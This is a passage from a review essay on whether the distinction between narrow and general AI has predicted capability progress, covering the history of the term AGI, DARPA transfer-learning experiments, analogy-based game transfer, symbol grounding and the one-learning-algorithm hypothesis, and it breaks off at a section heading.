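# How well the distinction between narrow and general AI has predicted progress in AI capabilities

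## What the distinction says and what it led people to expect

AI researchers have long divided their systems into narrow and general ones. A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks, and its makers have to rebuild or retrain it before it can do anything else. A general system can learn or perform a very wide range of tasks, usually judged against the range humans can handle. Such a system is commonly called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and for decades it was a goal nobody had reached.

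The stock example of narrow AI is a chess computer such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 and could do nothing else. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) wrote that it could not readily apply its skill to other kinds of problem "without substantial human reprogramming". They made the same complaint about Watson, the IBM program that defeated two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson's technology, and get people to score the relevant data, before it could be used in insurance or call-centre work. Adams and colleagues compared this to operating on a person's brain whenever they faced a new kind of task.

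The distinction was a safe description of the AI of its day. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2023) recalls that until very recently every system in practical use was so clearly narrow that no serious researcher said otherwise. But people also used the distinction to judge which research was worth backing and which tasks would stay out of AI's reach. Those judgements rest on predictions, which can be wrong even if the description was right.

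### Where the terms came from

In the 1950s, the founders of AI wanted to build general intelligence. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI describes how early attempts such as the General Problem Solver, and later Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, failed to meet their goals. Mainstream researchers then turned to problems in single domains, where they could prove theorems and measure results. A minority kept the original goal and eventually wanted a name to distinguish their work.

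The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or copy the brain.

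The researchers who made the phrase common did not know about Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel dates their version to about 2002. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title was too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Springer published the book in the mid-2000s, and a conference series spread the term further. Pennachin and Goertzel's own chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, explains the opposite term, "narrow AI", mostly through examples of programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving or theorem-proving.

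The futurist Ray Kurzweil gave a fuller definition in 2005, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026). He defined narrow AI as AI that performs a "useful and specific function" that once required human intelligence, and does so at least as well as people. Narrowness in this sense refers to the range of tasks a system can do, so a narrow system may be superhuman at its task.

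Kurzweil called the broad kind "strong AI", which can be confusing because the philosopher John Searle had used that phrase in 1980 for a claim about minds. On Searle's definition, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces, strong AI holds that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Weak AI treats the computer only as a tool for studying the mind. Neither definition depends on how broad a machine's abilities are. A machine could do every human job and have no experiences at all, as Gubrud allowed, and *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) also distinguishes broad ability from real mental states. Goertzel avoided the phrase partly because its opposite, "weak AI", is a poor description of a narrow system like Deep Blue, which was strong at chess.

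The meaning of "general" has remained unsettled. Pei Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, with updates up to 2026) distinguishes several definitions. The most widely accepted is that a general system can solve every problem that people can solve. A more mathematical definition requires it to solve every computable problem, which no real machine can do. Wang's own approach requires only that the system can try any problem it can represent. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same, but neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

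### The core AGI hypothesis

The distinction between narrow and general AI can still matter, even if the boundary is blurred, if the two differ in kind. Goertzel claimed in 2014 that they do, and called this the "core AGI hypothesis". In the wording he repeated in 2023, the creation and study of systems with broad scope and strong generalisation "is at bottom qualitatively different from" the creation and study of systems with much narrower scope and weaker generalisation. He gives human-level scope as an example of "broad", so the threshold is vague.

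The words "creation and study" make the hypothesis a claim about research as well as about machines. On this view, getting better at building narrow systems does not teach a laboratory how to build a general one. The hypothesis also joins scope and generalisation, though a system could have the first without the second. It might cover thousands of tasks because its makers trained it on them, and still do badly on anything else.

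According to Goertzel, most of the community around the AGI conferences, which began in 2006, worked under some version of the hypothesis. Researchers who came to AGI later, through the success of deep neural networks, often did not, and they tend to expect that gradual improvement of existing systems will lead to AGI.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the boundary between narrow and general AI. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and generality as the range of goals and environments in which that works. Because there are so many goals and environments, and no neutral way to count or weight them, they argue that every system is narrow in some respects and general in others. Goertzel partly agrees, since no real system has unlimited generality, but he does not think this is a decisive objection. He points out that biologists study viruses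 without a crisp definition of life. This seems a fair defence of the research field, but it gives less support to the claim that narrow and general AI differ in kind, which requires some break, even a fuzzy one, in the range of possible systems.

### Transfer, modality and two kinds of generality

Checking these claims requires the concept of transfer, which is better performance or faster learning on one task because of experience with another. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of an AGI that has learned chess and could apply its expertise to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. That would be near transfer, because the two games are similar. Far transfer occurs between tasks that share only some deeper structure, for example if practicing chess made someone better at planning a supply route. In negative transfer, experience with one task makes performance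 on another worse.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go by using the same learning procedure, playing against itself, for each game. That makes its method general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. A general system is one trained system that performs many tasks without retraining, as OpenAI's GPT-4 did in 2023 when a single network drafted letters, translated them and wrote computer code. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* therefore classifies AlphaZero as narrow AI. People who count a general method as general AI will date its arrival earlier than those who require a general system.

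GPT-4's breadth came from pretraining, in which OpenAI trained the network to predict the next piece of text across a huge and varied body of writing. OpenAI then adapted it to follow instructions and hold conversations. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound or robot movement. GPT-4 had two input modalities, text and images, and one output modality, text.

### Five predictions

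With these terms, the distinction yields five predictions about progress that evidence can bear on. Few people held all five.

| Prediction | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Work on narrow systems will not lead to general ones | Narrow systems improve for years with no gain in breadth, and general systems come out of a separate line of research | General systems grow out of methods that people developed for single tasks |
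| Transfer between domains marks the systems on the road to generality | Systems that carry skill across domains go on to widen their range, while others stall | Systems become broad without much transfer, or transfer well and stay confined |
| Generality needs several senses, and perhaps a body | Systems with one modality stall even on tasks outside perception, until they gain another | A system trained on text alone becomes broadly capable |
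| General systems will have a fairly even profile and gain abilities in roughly the human order | Scores in different areas rise together, and childhood skills arrive before expert ones | A system does expert work while failing at things that children manage |
| Certain tasks will fall only when general AI exists | The tasks defeat every specialised system, then fall to one that is general on other evidence | A specialised or plainly limited system does one of them |

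The AGI community was the most confident that narrow systems would not add up to a general one. Wang and Goertzel report that most AGI researchers thought combining special-purpose systems could not produce a general system, which would need a different design, often based on a blueprint of the whole. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* puts it more bluntly: "a pile of narrow intelligences will never add up to a general intelligence". Its reason is that generality lies in the integration between abilities, which adding more abilities does not provide.

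Kurzweil, who helped to popularise the word "narrow", expected the opposite. He thought researchers would refine and combine their methods, and narrow AI would "become less narrow". The AI developer Peter Voss (2002) took a middle view in *Essentials of general intelligence*. He thought ordinary domain-specific research would eventually converge with AGI, but slowly and wastefully unless somebody steered it. Much of this dispute depends on what counts as narrow work. The argument about piles applies to combining finished products, but not to a learning technique that researchers invent for translation and then apply to many other tasks.

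The expectation of transfer had wider support, partly because it was nearly true by definition. Goertzel describes a narrow system as one that cannot generalise to contexts very unlike those it has seen, and that people usually have to reprogram after even a small change of context. Similarly, the first requirement Adams and colleagues list is that a new task should not require anyone to reprogram the system. As a forecast, though, transfer is hard to check, because broad coverage in the training data can look like transfer. Goertzel argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were still narrow, though broader in scope than any single human mind, and proposed the term "closed-scope" for them. A user who sees such a model handle an unusual request cannot tell whether it applied something learned in another domain or had been trained on similar requests. A proper test compares systems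 with and without experience of the other domain, or uses tasks shown to be absent from the training data.

Voss makes the fullest case for requiring senses and action. Voss argues that concepts get their meaning from features the system senses in the world, which is called grounding. Several senses supply context for one another, and the system must also act, if only to explore. The world can be virtual, so a physical body is optional. Gubrud requires none of this, only the abilities relevant to the job. The prediction that a system without senses will be held back is trivial if it means that a system without a camera cannot describe what is in front of it, but it is substantive if it also covers tasks that can be set and answered entirely in writing.

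The expectation of a humanlike profile took different forms. The 2012 roadmap by Adams and colleagues arranged its milestones along human development from birth to adulthood. Voss started from the animal level, with perception and learning first and language and formal logic later. Gubrud doubted the idea early on and thought AI would probably pass through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". By 2023 Goertzel, a co-author of the 2012 roadmap, also expected that any machine able to match people in every area would be vastly better than them in several. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason why a machine with a different architecture would share human strengths and blind spots.

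A definition can also make evenness a requirement. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard and gives ten broad abilities 10% of the score each, so a system with a serious gap in one of them cannot reach 100%. No lopsided system can refute this definition, because it only sets which systems count as AGI. The prediction of evenness is about what engineers will actually build. That prediction could be partly wrong, since abilities might arrive in an order unlike the human one and still even out later.

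Goertzel confirms that many experts thought particular tasks would have to wait for general AI, and the field called such tasks "AI-complete". *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2014), a survey of the field, makes a related assumption. It treats passing the Turing test, in which a machine must convince human judges in conversation that it is a person, or building a robot that can graduate from school or university, as a fairly straightforward sign of human-level AGI. It describes measures of partial progress as far more contentious.

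Chess shows how easily a prediction of this kind can become impossible to refute. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recount that many people once considered mastery of chess a pinnacle of human intellect, but decided it was not enough when machines achieved it. If a task is removed from the list of those said to require general AI as soon as a narrow system does it, or if doing the task is taken as proof that the system is general, no result could count against the prediction. A fair test needs a list of tasks set in advance and a measure of generality that excludes those tasks.

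## Transfer between domains as a test of generality, 1995 to 2011

Of the five predictions, the one about transfer was the easiest to test by experiment. A researcher trains a program on one task, gives it a second task, and compares its performance with that of a program that never learned the first. From 2005 the US military's research agency, DARPA, paid several laboratories to run such comparisons, and outside organisations administered some of the tests.

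The question of transfer came from psychology, where Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published a study in 1901 of whether improving one mental function makes people better at others. Machine learning researchers took it up in the mid-1990s. Sebastian Thrun asked in 1996 whether learning the n-th thing is any easier than learning the first. In 1997 Rich Caruana published work on multitask learning, a method of training one neural network on several related tasks at once so that the tasks could share internal features.

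### The argument for transfer

In *Transfer Learning and Intelligence*, presented at an AGI conference, Taylor, Kuhlmann and Stone (2008) argued that transfer was the key to the kind of learning general intelligence needs. They reasoned that a general agent has to learn because no designer can foresee every situation. To learn how to act, it would probably use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. Nobody has to supply correct answers, but the method is slow, and many algorithms of the time needed millions of examples. An agent that took months or years to master each simple task would hardly count as general, so it would have to reuse what it had learned on earlier tasks.

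Their example is a household transport assistant that fetches groceries, drives the children to school and collects the parents from work. These jobs all require driving, navigation, scheduling and knowledge of traffic law. The owners would expect the assistant to learn a new errand, such as taking laundry to the cleaner, much faster than it learned its first.

This is a good argument for wanting transfer in an agent that starts each task with little relevant knowledge and learns by trial and error. It is a weaker argument for using transfer as a general criterion, because an agent could also handle a new task if its earlier training already covered it or if it could work out a plan from a description. Taylor and colleagues make a more modest claim in places, calling transfer "one reasonable criterion for intelligence".

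Psychologists have found little evidence of far transfer even in people, who are supposed to be the model of general intelligence, as Gorski and Laird (2007) note in *Investigating Transfer Learning in the Urban Combat Testbed*. In a 1985 study, people who had learned to solve one puzzle showed little benefit on another with exactly the same structure but a different presentation. There are anecdotes of far transfer, including one that Taylor and Stone (2011) retell in *An Introduction to Intertask Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, in which the chess champion Mikhail Tal noticed that ice hockey players stay around the goal even when the puck is far away, and tried placing his pieces around the enemy king in a similar way. But if far transfer is rare in people, a test that requires it sets a higher standard than ordinary human generality.

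Taylor, Kuhlmann and Stone's experiment was much smaller in scope than their argument. In the game Mummy Maze, an explorer has to reach an exit before a mummy catches him. The mummy takes two steps for each of his, but it follows a fixed rule, so he can lure it into a dead end. The program first solved 20 random practice mazes in which it was given the walls and the mummy's rule. It grouped positions by the walls next to the mummy and the direction of the explorer, which reduced 4,096 exact positions to 128 kinds, and counted how often each kind led to a win. It then used these counts to guide its search in new mazes, where the mummy followed a different rule.

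Transfer cut the number of search steps by 27%. The saving fell to 8% when the starting positions and the exit could both vary across the whole board, but recovered to 30% when the exit stayed in the southwest quarter, where it had been during practice. So the transferred knowledge included a bias towards that corner. The researchers had also designed the 128 categories by hand and chosen the kind of practice maze. They regarded choosing a suitable source task as harder than transferring from it, and left that choice to future work.

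### General Game Playing

Mummy Maze was a sample game from General Game Playing, a competition developed at Stanford that tests generality in another way. AAAI, the main American AI association, had run it every year since 2005. Each program receives the rules of games its programmers have not seen and must play them without their help. Entrants therefore cannot build in knowledge of a particular game, the way Deep Blue's engineers could with chess.

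The organisers write the rules in a logical language with a small fixed vocabulary for things like legal moves, the next state of the board and the end of the game. All other words can be arbitrary. A program deduces its legal moves from the rules and the current position. It can then look ahead through possible moves, much as a chess program does, but it has to discover for itself which positions are promising.

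By the definitions used so far, a good entrant is a general system within a narrow family of tasks. One program plays many games without anyone rebuilding it, but only games that the language can describe, which at the time meant deterministic games with a finite number of positions and no hidden information. It does not need transfer, because it can search from the rules alone and discard everything it learned when the game ends. The competition therefore already showed, on a small scale, that a system can handle many tasks without transferring what it learns between them.

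### DARPA's levels of transfer

DARPA's Transfer Learning program measured transfer directly. *Effective Bayesian Transfer Learning* (Lozano-Perez and Kaelbling, 2010), the final report on a Berkeley project that ran from September 2005 to September 2009, gives a practical motive: adaptive systems needed fresh training data for every new situation, and building that data was the most expensive part of deploying them. Early applications included surveillance, robot vision and filling databases from ordinary text. The project faced a go/no-go test each year.

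In 2005 DARPA defined ten levels of transfer, meant to range from near to far. Each level describes a relation between a source task, which the learner is given first, and a target task, on which evaluators score the learner.

The Urban Combat Testbed, a modified version of the shooting game *Quake III Arena*, implemented the first eight levels, with five scenarios for each. The player had to find and defuse a bomb in a virtual town as fast as possible, getting past obstacles such as fences and locked doors. *Graph-Based Analysis of Human Transfer Learning Using a Game Testbed* (Cook, Holder and Youngblood, 2007) describes how the tasks changed.

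| Level | Change from source to target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parameterising | Same parts and layout, different measurements | A barrier the player can jump is longer |
| 2. Extrapolating | New measurements force a different solution | An impassable barrier grows, so the player needs another route |
| 3. Restructuring | The same steps in a different order | A jumpable barrier and an impassable one swap places |
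| 4. Extending | The same steps, repeated more often | Four layers of obstacles replace two |
| 5. Restyling | The same solution with different-looking parts | Two buttons open a door in place of two keys |
| 6. Composing | The target combines two source tasks | A route from one task, a way past barriers from another |
| 7. Abstracting | The same structure with different details | The player shoots open a wooden door instead of unlocking a steel one |
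| 8. Generalising | The same actions on different objects | The bomb sits among breakable trees instead of boxes |

Gorski and Laird point out that a level can describe either how the task changes or the reasoning a learner needs to cope with the change. The testbed's designers controlled the changes and intended each one to evoke the matching kind of reasoning, but the score measured only how quickly the player finished and how many penalties it incurred.

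### Scoring transfer

The basic test of transfer compares a learner that trains only on task B with one that trains on task A first. Experience with A may let the learner start B at a higher level, which researchers call a jump start. It may also help the learner improve faster or perform better in the end.

For the Urban Combat Testbed, Gorski and Laird used a measure called the calibrated transfer ratio:

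`1 - (P* - P_AB) / (P* - P_B)`

P_B is the learner's performance on B alone, P_AB is its performance on B after A, and P* is the best possible performance. Suppose the best possible time for finding the bomb is 40 seconds, an agent with no experience takes 140 seconds, and an agent that has done the source task takes 80. The ratio is 1 - (40 - 80)/(40 - 140), or 0.6, because the agent that has done the source task is 60 seconds faster, out of a possible 100.

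The calibration makes tasks of different lengths comparable. If every route took 120 seconds longer, the three times would be 160, 260 and 200 seconds, and the calibrated ratio would still be 0.6. Dividing the time with transfer by the time without it would give 0.57 for the short route and 0.77 for the long one, although transfer saves 60 seconds on both.

Nobody knew the optimal performance on these tasks, so Gorski and Laird estimated it in two ways, from the best score of a trained human player and from the best score of their own agent. The agent's best score is the easier standard to meet, because the agent steered clumsily and could not match a good human even with perfect knowledge of the map.

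Normalized regret measures the effect of transfer over a whole period of learning. A researcher plots the learner's best game score so far against the number of trials, once with transfer and once without it. The regret score is the area between the two curves as a percentage of the box around them. If the box spans 0 to 100 points, and the learner averages 40 without transfer and 70 with it, the score is 30. Despite the name, a high score means that transfer helped, and a score below zero indicates negative transfer.

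Both measures exclude the time spent learning the source task, as did most research of the period, according to Taylor and Stone. Whether that time should count depends on the purpose, and including it can reverse a result. In the Mummy Maze experiments, transfer cut the estimated time for an average small maze from 178 seconds to about 130, but the practice mazes took another 372 seconds. With larger mazes and half as many practice mazes, the total time including practice fell from 563 seconds to 461. A laboratory that expects hundreds of related tasks can spread the practice time over all of them, but if it has only one task, it may do better to learn that task from scratch.

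### Passing the test without abstract reasoning

Gorski and Laird's agent, UCTBot, ran on Soar, a long-established software framework for building agents that reason with rules. The researchers wrote over 530 of the agent's more than 600 rules for this work. The agent received symbols and coordinates describing its current region, the openings to neighbouring regions and any visible objects, rather than an image of the screen. As it moved, it built a map and recorded which action worked on which type of obstacle.

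The researchers used the same agent for every level and gave it one attempt at the source task before the target. The agent carried its map and records of obstacles into the target task unchanged. The researchers deliberately gave it no ability to draw analogies or reorganise what it had learned, and planned to add more sophisticated reasoning if this simple approach failed.

Transfer achieved between 32% and 81% of the improvement available relative to the agent's own best performance, depending on the level. Relative to the human standard, the range was 25% to 68%. These averages exclude nine of the 40 scenarios, which the agent could not solve even in principle.

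The results also did not follow the supposed order from near to far transfer. Scenario scores averaged about 55% for level 8, where the player applies old actions to new objects, and about 40% for level 3, where familiar steps change places. Gorski and Laird warn against using these scores to rank how hard the kinds of transfer are, because crowded obstacles disrupted the agent's steering regardless of what the level was supposed to test.

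They then removed parts of what the agent had learned before it started the target task. Averaged across the 31 scenarios, and measured against the agent's own best performance, their results come out as follows:

| What the agent carried over | Share of available improvement |
|---|---|
| The map and the records of obstacles | 53% |
| The map only | 52% |
| The goal's coordinates and the records of obstacles | 46% |
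| The records of obstacles only | 3% |

The goal's coordinates are a tiny part of the map, but together with the obstacle records they recovered most of the gain, because the testbed gave the agent a symbol for the region that contained the bomb. An agent that had passed through that region during the source task could look up its coordinates and head straight there, while the symbol was useless to an agent that had never seen the region. Heading straight there usually worked because the town had few dead ends.

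At levels 7 and 8, which were meant to require the most abstraction, the agent did slightly better on average with only the goal's coordinates and the obstacle records than with everything it had learned. At level 5, however, the same limited knowledge left the agent a little worse off than no transfer, largely because of one very bad scenario. Gorski and Laird ran out of computing time before they could test the coordinates alone. Their conclusion that the coordinates would be enough is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because the obstacle records helped very little.

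The highest scores could also reflect a weak comparison agent. In one level 6 scenario, transfer achieved 90% of the available improvement. The agent lost 100 points for every second it touched an electrical barrier in the town, and nobody had written a rule telling it to avoid the barrier. The agent without experience wandered into the barrier while searching for the bomb, but the experienced agent went directly to the bomb and mostly missed the barrier. Adding that rule would have improved the untrained agent and lowered the transfer score.

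The testbed had a similar problem with people. Cook and colleagues analysed 2,465 games by human volunteers, only some of whom had trained on the source tasks. The trained players did better over the run of target games at all eight levels, and the difference was statistically significant at five. The researchers used software to find recurring routes in the logs, and found that untrained players circled the streets looking for the bomb, while trained players took more direct routes. At levels 1 to 3, these patterns were too similar to show that players were using the kind of transfer each level was supposed to test. The trained players had clearly learned something useful, but it may often have been the same thing UCTBot learned.

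### Transfer by analogy

Other teams in the program did build systems that reason by analogy. Kenneth Forbus's group at Northwestern University used structure mapping, a psychological theory that people compare two situations by matching the relations within them. For example, an atom resembles a solar system because small objects go around a large one in both, even though the objects themselves have little in common.

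In *Measuring the level of transfer learning by an AP Physics problem-solver*, Klenk and Forbus (2007) applied the method to an American physics exam for secondary-school students. Their program began with basic mathematics and a large store of everyday concepts but no physics equations. It got those from worked solutions to earlier problems. If an old problem had an astronaut throwing a baseball and a new one had an alien throwing a rock, the program matched the two throws and inferred from the old solution that the rock's speed at the top of its flight was zero.

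The Educational Testing Service, which runs the exam, administered the test using variations of four problem types. Klenk, Aha and Molineaux (2011), in *The Case for Case-Based Transfer Learning*, report that 20 worked source problems gave the program an average initial advantage of 95.8 percentage points over starting with none. The program scored 100% at five of the six levels tested and 75% at the other, where problems combined several earlier ones. It did far better than UCTBot, and it depended on analogy, since it had no other source of equations. But Klenk and Forbus classed all six levels as near transfer. The four problem types represented about a fifth of the mechanics part of the exam, and people had translated every problem into logical statements before the program received it.

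The most ambitious attempt at far transfer used games written in the language of General Game Playing. *Transfer Learning through Analogy in Games* (Hinrichs and Forbus, 2011) describes a system that learned simple games of movement and combat. In one, an explorer crosses obstacles to reach an exit; in another, a soldier hunts terrorists in a maze; in a third, a hero collects weapons and magic items and escapes from a dungeon. The system analysed the rules to find which terms stood for movement, places and quantities such as health. It then experimented, for instance by walking the hero up to a snake, which killed the hero. After a win, it worked back through the record of the game to build a plan made of reusable steps.

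To transfer a plan to a new game, where every name could be different, the system had to translate the plan's terms by comparing the roles that terms played in each game. If reading a scroll changed the hero's health in one game and drinking a potion did so in another, the system could match reading with drinking and scroll with potion. It then tried the translated plan and discarded the parts that did not work.

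The evaluation was stricter than most because an independent evaluator designed the scenarios and withheld the final games until testing began, when the researchers could no longer change the system. Across 34 scenarios and 329 trials of the target games, the average regret score was 27.38. The system did well when the evaluator kept a game's structure but renamed everything in it.

Scores dropped sharply when the source and target were different types of game. The distance between the games may not explain the drop, because the system had mastered only one of the eight source games in that condition and had nothing to transfer from the other seven. The evaluator had altered the source games to make sure they contained a strategy worth transferring, and the alterations made them too hard to learn. One game had a scroll that worked like a grenade, and the system had no way to learn about its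 timing and range. Hinrichs and Forbus acknowledge that the experiment did not separate the difficulty of learning a game from the distance between games.

They argue that transfer worked remarkably well whenever the system had mastered the source game. Their own check of the matches gives some reason to doubt this for games of different types. Of the matches that their two techniques proposed between differently named terms, 75% and 59% were correct overall, but only 24% and 42% were correct between different types of game. Better learning of the source games would probably have helped, but the system might still have had trouble translating what it learned.

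Even the successes had a further limit, because the evaluator gave the system the relevant source game along with the target. Hinrichs and Forbus say that nearly all far-transfer experiments they knew of did this, and that a realistic system would have to find a useful precedent by itself in a broad store of experience. The physics program did retrieve its own examples, but from a small library of similar exam problems. Retrieval may be the larger part of the problem of transfer. People find it hard too, and often miss a useful analogy until somebody points it out.

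### What the scores measured

The DARPA experiments compared the same learner's performance on a target task with and without earlier experience of a source task, so a reliable difference showed that the earlier experience had affected performance. Many later claims about generality lack such a comparison.

A transfer score did not show how different the two tasks were, though. Klenk and colleagues write that researchers typically redefine the distance between tasks for each evaluation, because no common measure covers both physics problems and strategy games. Hinrichs and Forbus count every pair of their games as far transfer because the two games use different terms. Different terms are an obstacle for a program that matches symbols, but a person might regard a renamed game as the same game. A 60% improvement in one laboratory's "far" condition therefore cannot be compared with a 60% improvement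 in another's.

A transfer score also did not show how broad a system was. UCTBot gained from experience at all eight levels, but it could only look for bombs in one video game. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that transfer marks progress toward generality, since the agent never carried skill out of that game. It does show that a system can score well on a graded series of transfer tests without any of the breadth that people wanted the tests to detect.

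A capable system can get a low transfer score. The calibrated ratio measures how much of the gap between untrained and perfect performance a learner closes, so a system that is already good at the target task has little left to gain, and for one that is perfect without the source task, the formula would divide by zero. In one level 7 scenario, the entrances to the right building were easy to see, so UCTBot did very well without experience and its transfer score was -2%. The problem would be much worse for a system that could do most new tasks immediately, as later language models often can from a few examples in the prompt (in-context learning).

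DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018), which announced another research program, described AI systems as still limited to the tasks their designers had in mind and unable to adapt outside their programming or training. An agency launching a program has an incentive to stress the limits of existing systems, but the earlier experiments do not contradict this description.

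In one strand of the Transfer Learning program, Andrew Ng's group at Stanford worked on "self-taught learning", in which a program finds general patterns in plentiful unlabelled data and then uses them for tasks where labelled examples are scarce. The group took patterns from news articles and applied them to 50 tasks of sorting web pages and 10 of sorting newsgroup posts. Lozano-Perez and Kaelbling, who describe the work, put the average improvement in accuracy at 10% to 30%. The method resembled, on a small scale, the pretraining later used to build GPT-4. It did not fit DARPA's levels very well, because they describe how one task differs from another, and these patterns came from a collection of articles rather than from a task.

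## Senses, bodies and stages of childhood as tests, 1990s to 2014

The systems in DARPA's transfer experiments received their tasks mostly as symbols. Many researchers thought such a system could never become general, however well it transferred what it learned to new tasks. They expected generality to require senses, probably several, and some expected machines to gain abilities in roughly the order that children do.

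### The symbol grounding problem

The best-known argument for senses came from the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He was writing about symbol systems, programs that combine tokens according to explicit rules. The rules depend only on the shapes of the tokens, so a program can apply them without access to what the tokens stand for. People supply any meaning they read into the results. Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system itself.

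Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters. An adult might just manage it, as codebreakers do, by relying on a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thought someone with no first language could not, even with access to all of Chinese literature.

Harnad's proposed solution was to build symbols up from perception, and he concluded that this route, "from the ground up", was the only workable one. To tell two horses apart, a system needs internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the eye. To call something a horse, it needs to keep only the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these from labelled examples. The system can then combine the names it has learned. If it recognises horses and stripes by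 sight, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could identify the first zebra it sees.

The zebra example also shows that, in Harnad's argument, a system has to connect only a basic set of words to the senses and can learn the rest from descriptions. He does not say how large that set has to be.

A forecast of capabilities depends on whether a system without grounding would fail at tasks or would only lack real understanding. Harnad wrote in a footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind. AI researchers have no reason to demand intrinsic meaning if symbols alone produce all the performance they want. But he suspected that performance would suffer too, especially in robotics and machine vision. He described programs that answer questions about a scene sensibly and then turn out to lack a basic fact, such as that a phone still exists after someone hangs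 up and leaves the room. A programmer can add the missing fact, but Harnad expected such surprises to continue endlessly.

The prediction about performance originally applied only to symbolic programs. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's attack on strong AI also covered neural networks, while Harnad's did not, and that Harnad hoped a hybrid of symbolic programs and neural networks would solve the grounding problem. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) extends the grounding requirement to any system that links its representations to one another by statistical association and has no link to the physical world or to experience, but accepts that such a system's outputs can look appropriate. In that form the requirement concerns meaning, and good performance would not count against it, so it is of little use to a forecaster.

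Harnad suggested a behavioural test, which he called the Total Turing Test. A machine would have to match people at telling apart, identifying and handling objects, as well as at conversation. He thought the ordinary Turing test was inconclusive because a machine could take it using only symbols.

### How many senses a general system needs

Voss also wanted concepts to come from perception, and expected a general system to learn new patterns through different senses in many environments. One planned test for his company's prototype was a simulated assistant for sight. A trainer would move its "eye" around pictures of rooms by voice command and teach it the names of objects. The assistant would have to identify at least a hundred objects and learn new rooms and words easily.

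Yet Voss planned to give his prototypes very limited senses and movement. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was severely paralysed, as evidence that high intelligence does not require full senses and movement. The examples show that no particular sense is essential. But Keller learned language through touch, and Hawking grew up able to move, so neither case shows that a mind could develop from text alone.

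### One learning algorithm

If each sense needed its own way of learning, engineers would have to solve a new problem for every sense they added. Experiments by Mriganka Sur's group at MIT suggested that the brain may not need a separate way of learning for each sense. The group operated on ferrets one day after birth, removing the normal input to the part of the thalamus that relays sound. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into that part instead, and it then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex.

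*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports how the rewired ferrets' auditory cortex responded to striped patterns when the animals were adults. Its cells preferred lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and were about as selective. Cells with similar preferences were grouped together, forming a map. The map was less orderly than a normal one and had only a quarter as many points where all the preferred angles meet. In a companion experiment, described in MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, the researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond to light and sound. The animals treated signals that reached the auditory cortex from the eyes as light.

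Some AI researchers connected such findings with the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's older idea that the brain's sensory areas learn in much the same way. One of them was Andrew Ng, whose group had worked on self-taught learning for DARPA. The Dish's *Algorithm Intelligence* (2013) quotes a magazine article in which Ng recalls the earlier view that intelligence comes from thousands of simple agents. Engineers believed they would have to build a separate module for each ability, such as language or speech, which seemed an impossible amount of work. If one algorithm could learn all these abilities, they would only need to find it and supply the data.

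Saxe, Bhand and colleagues in Ng's group tested the idea in 2011. In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, they ran five learning algorithms on images, sounds and touch data. To make the touch data, volunteers in latex gloves picked up powdered objects 1,248 times, and the powder left on the gloves showed where each object had pressed. From each kind of data, the algorithms developed detectors that broadly resembled cells in the matching area of an animal's cortex. They also reproduced some effects of an unusual upbringing. Kittens that wear goggles showing mostly lines at one angle grow up with more cells than usual tuned to that angle, and the models developed a similar excess of detectors when the researchers filtered their images in the same way.

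All five algorithms fitted about equally well, so the comparison could not identify the one the brain uses, if there is one. They also shared some failures, such as failing to reproduce a feature of how auditory cells respond to changes over time. Both this study and the ferret experiments dealt with early sensory processing, so neither provides direct evidence that the same algorithm would produce planning or language. Sur told MIT News that experience does not "write on a blank slate". The rewired cortex kept some features of auditory cortex and handled vision less well than visual cortex does.

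Even if the one-algorithm argument is right, it supports the idea of a general learning method but provides little evidence about general systems. The ferret's auditory cortex learned to process sight instead of sound, much as AlphaZero's procedure trained a separate network for each game. The experiments did not show that anything learned through one sense helped with another. The argument also gives no reason to think that generality needs several senses, since a method that works on any kind of input might get a long way with only one.

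### Training on sound and testing on sight

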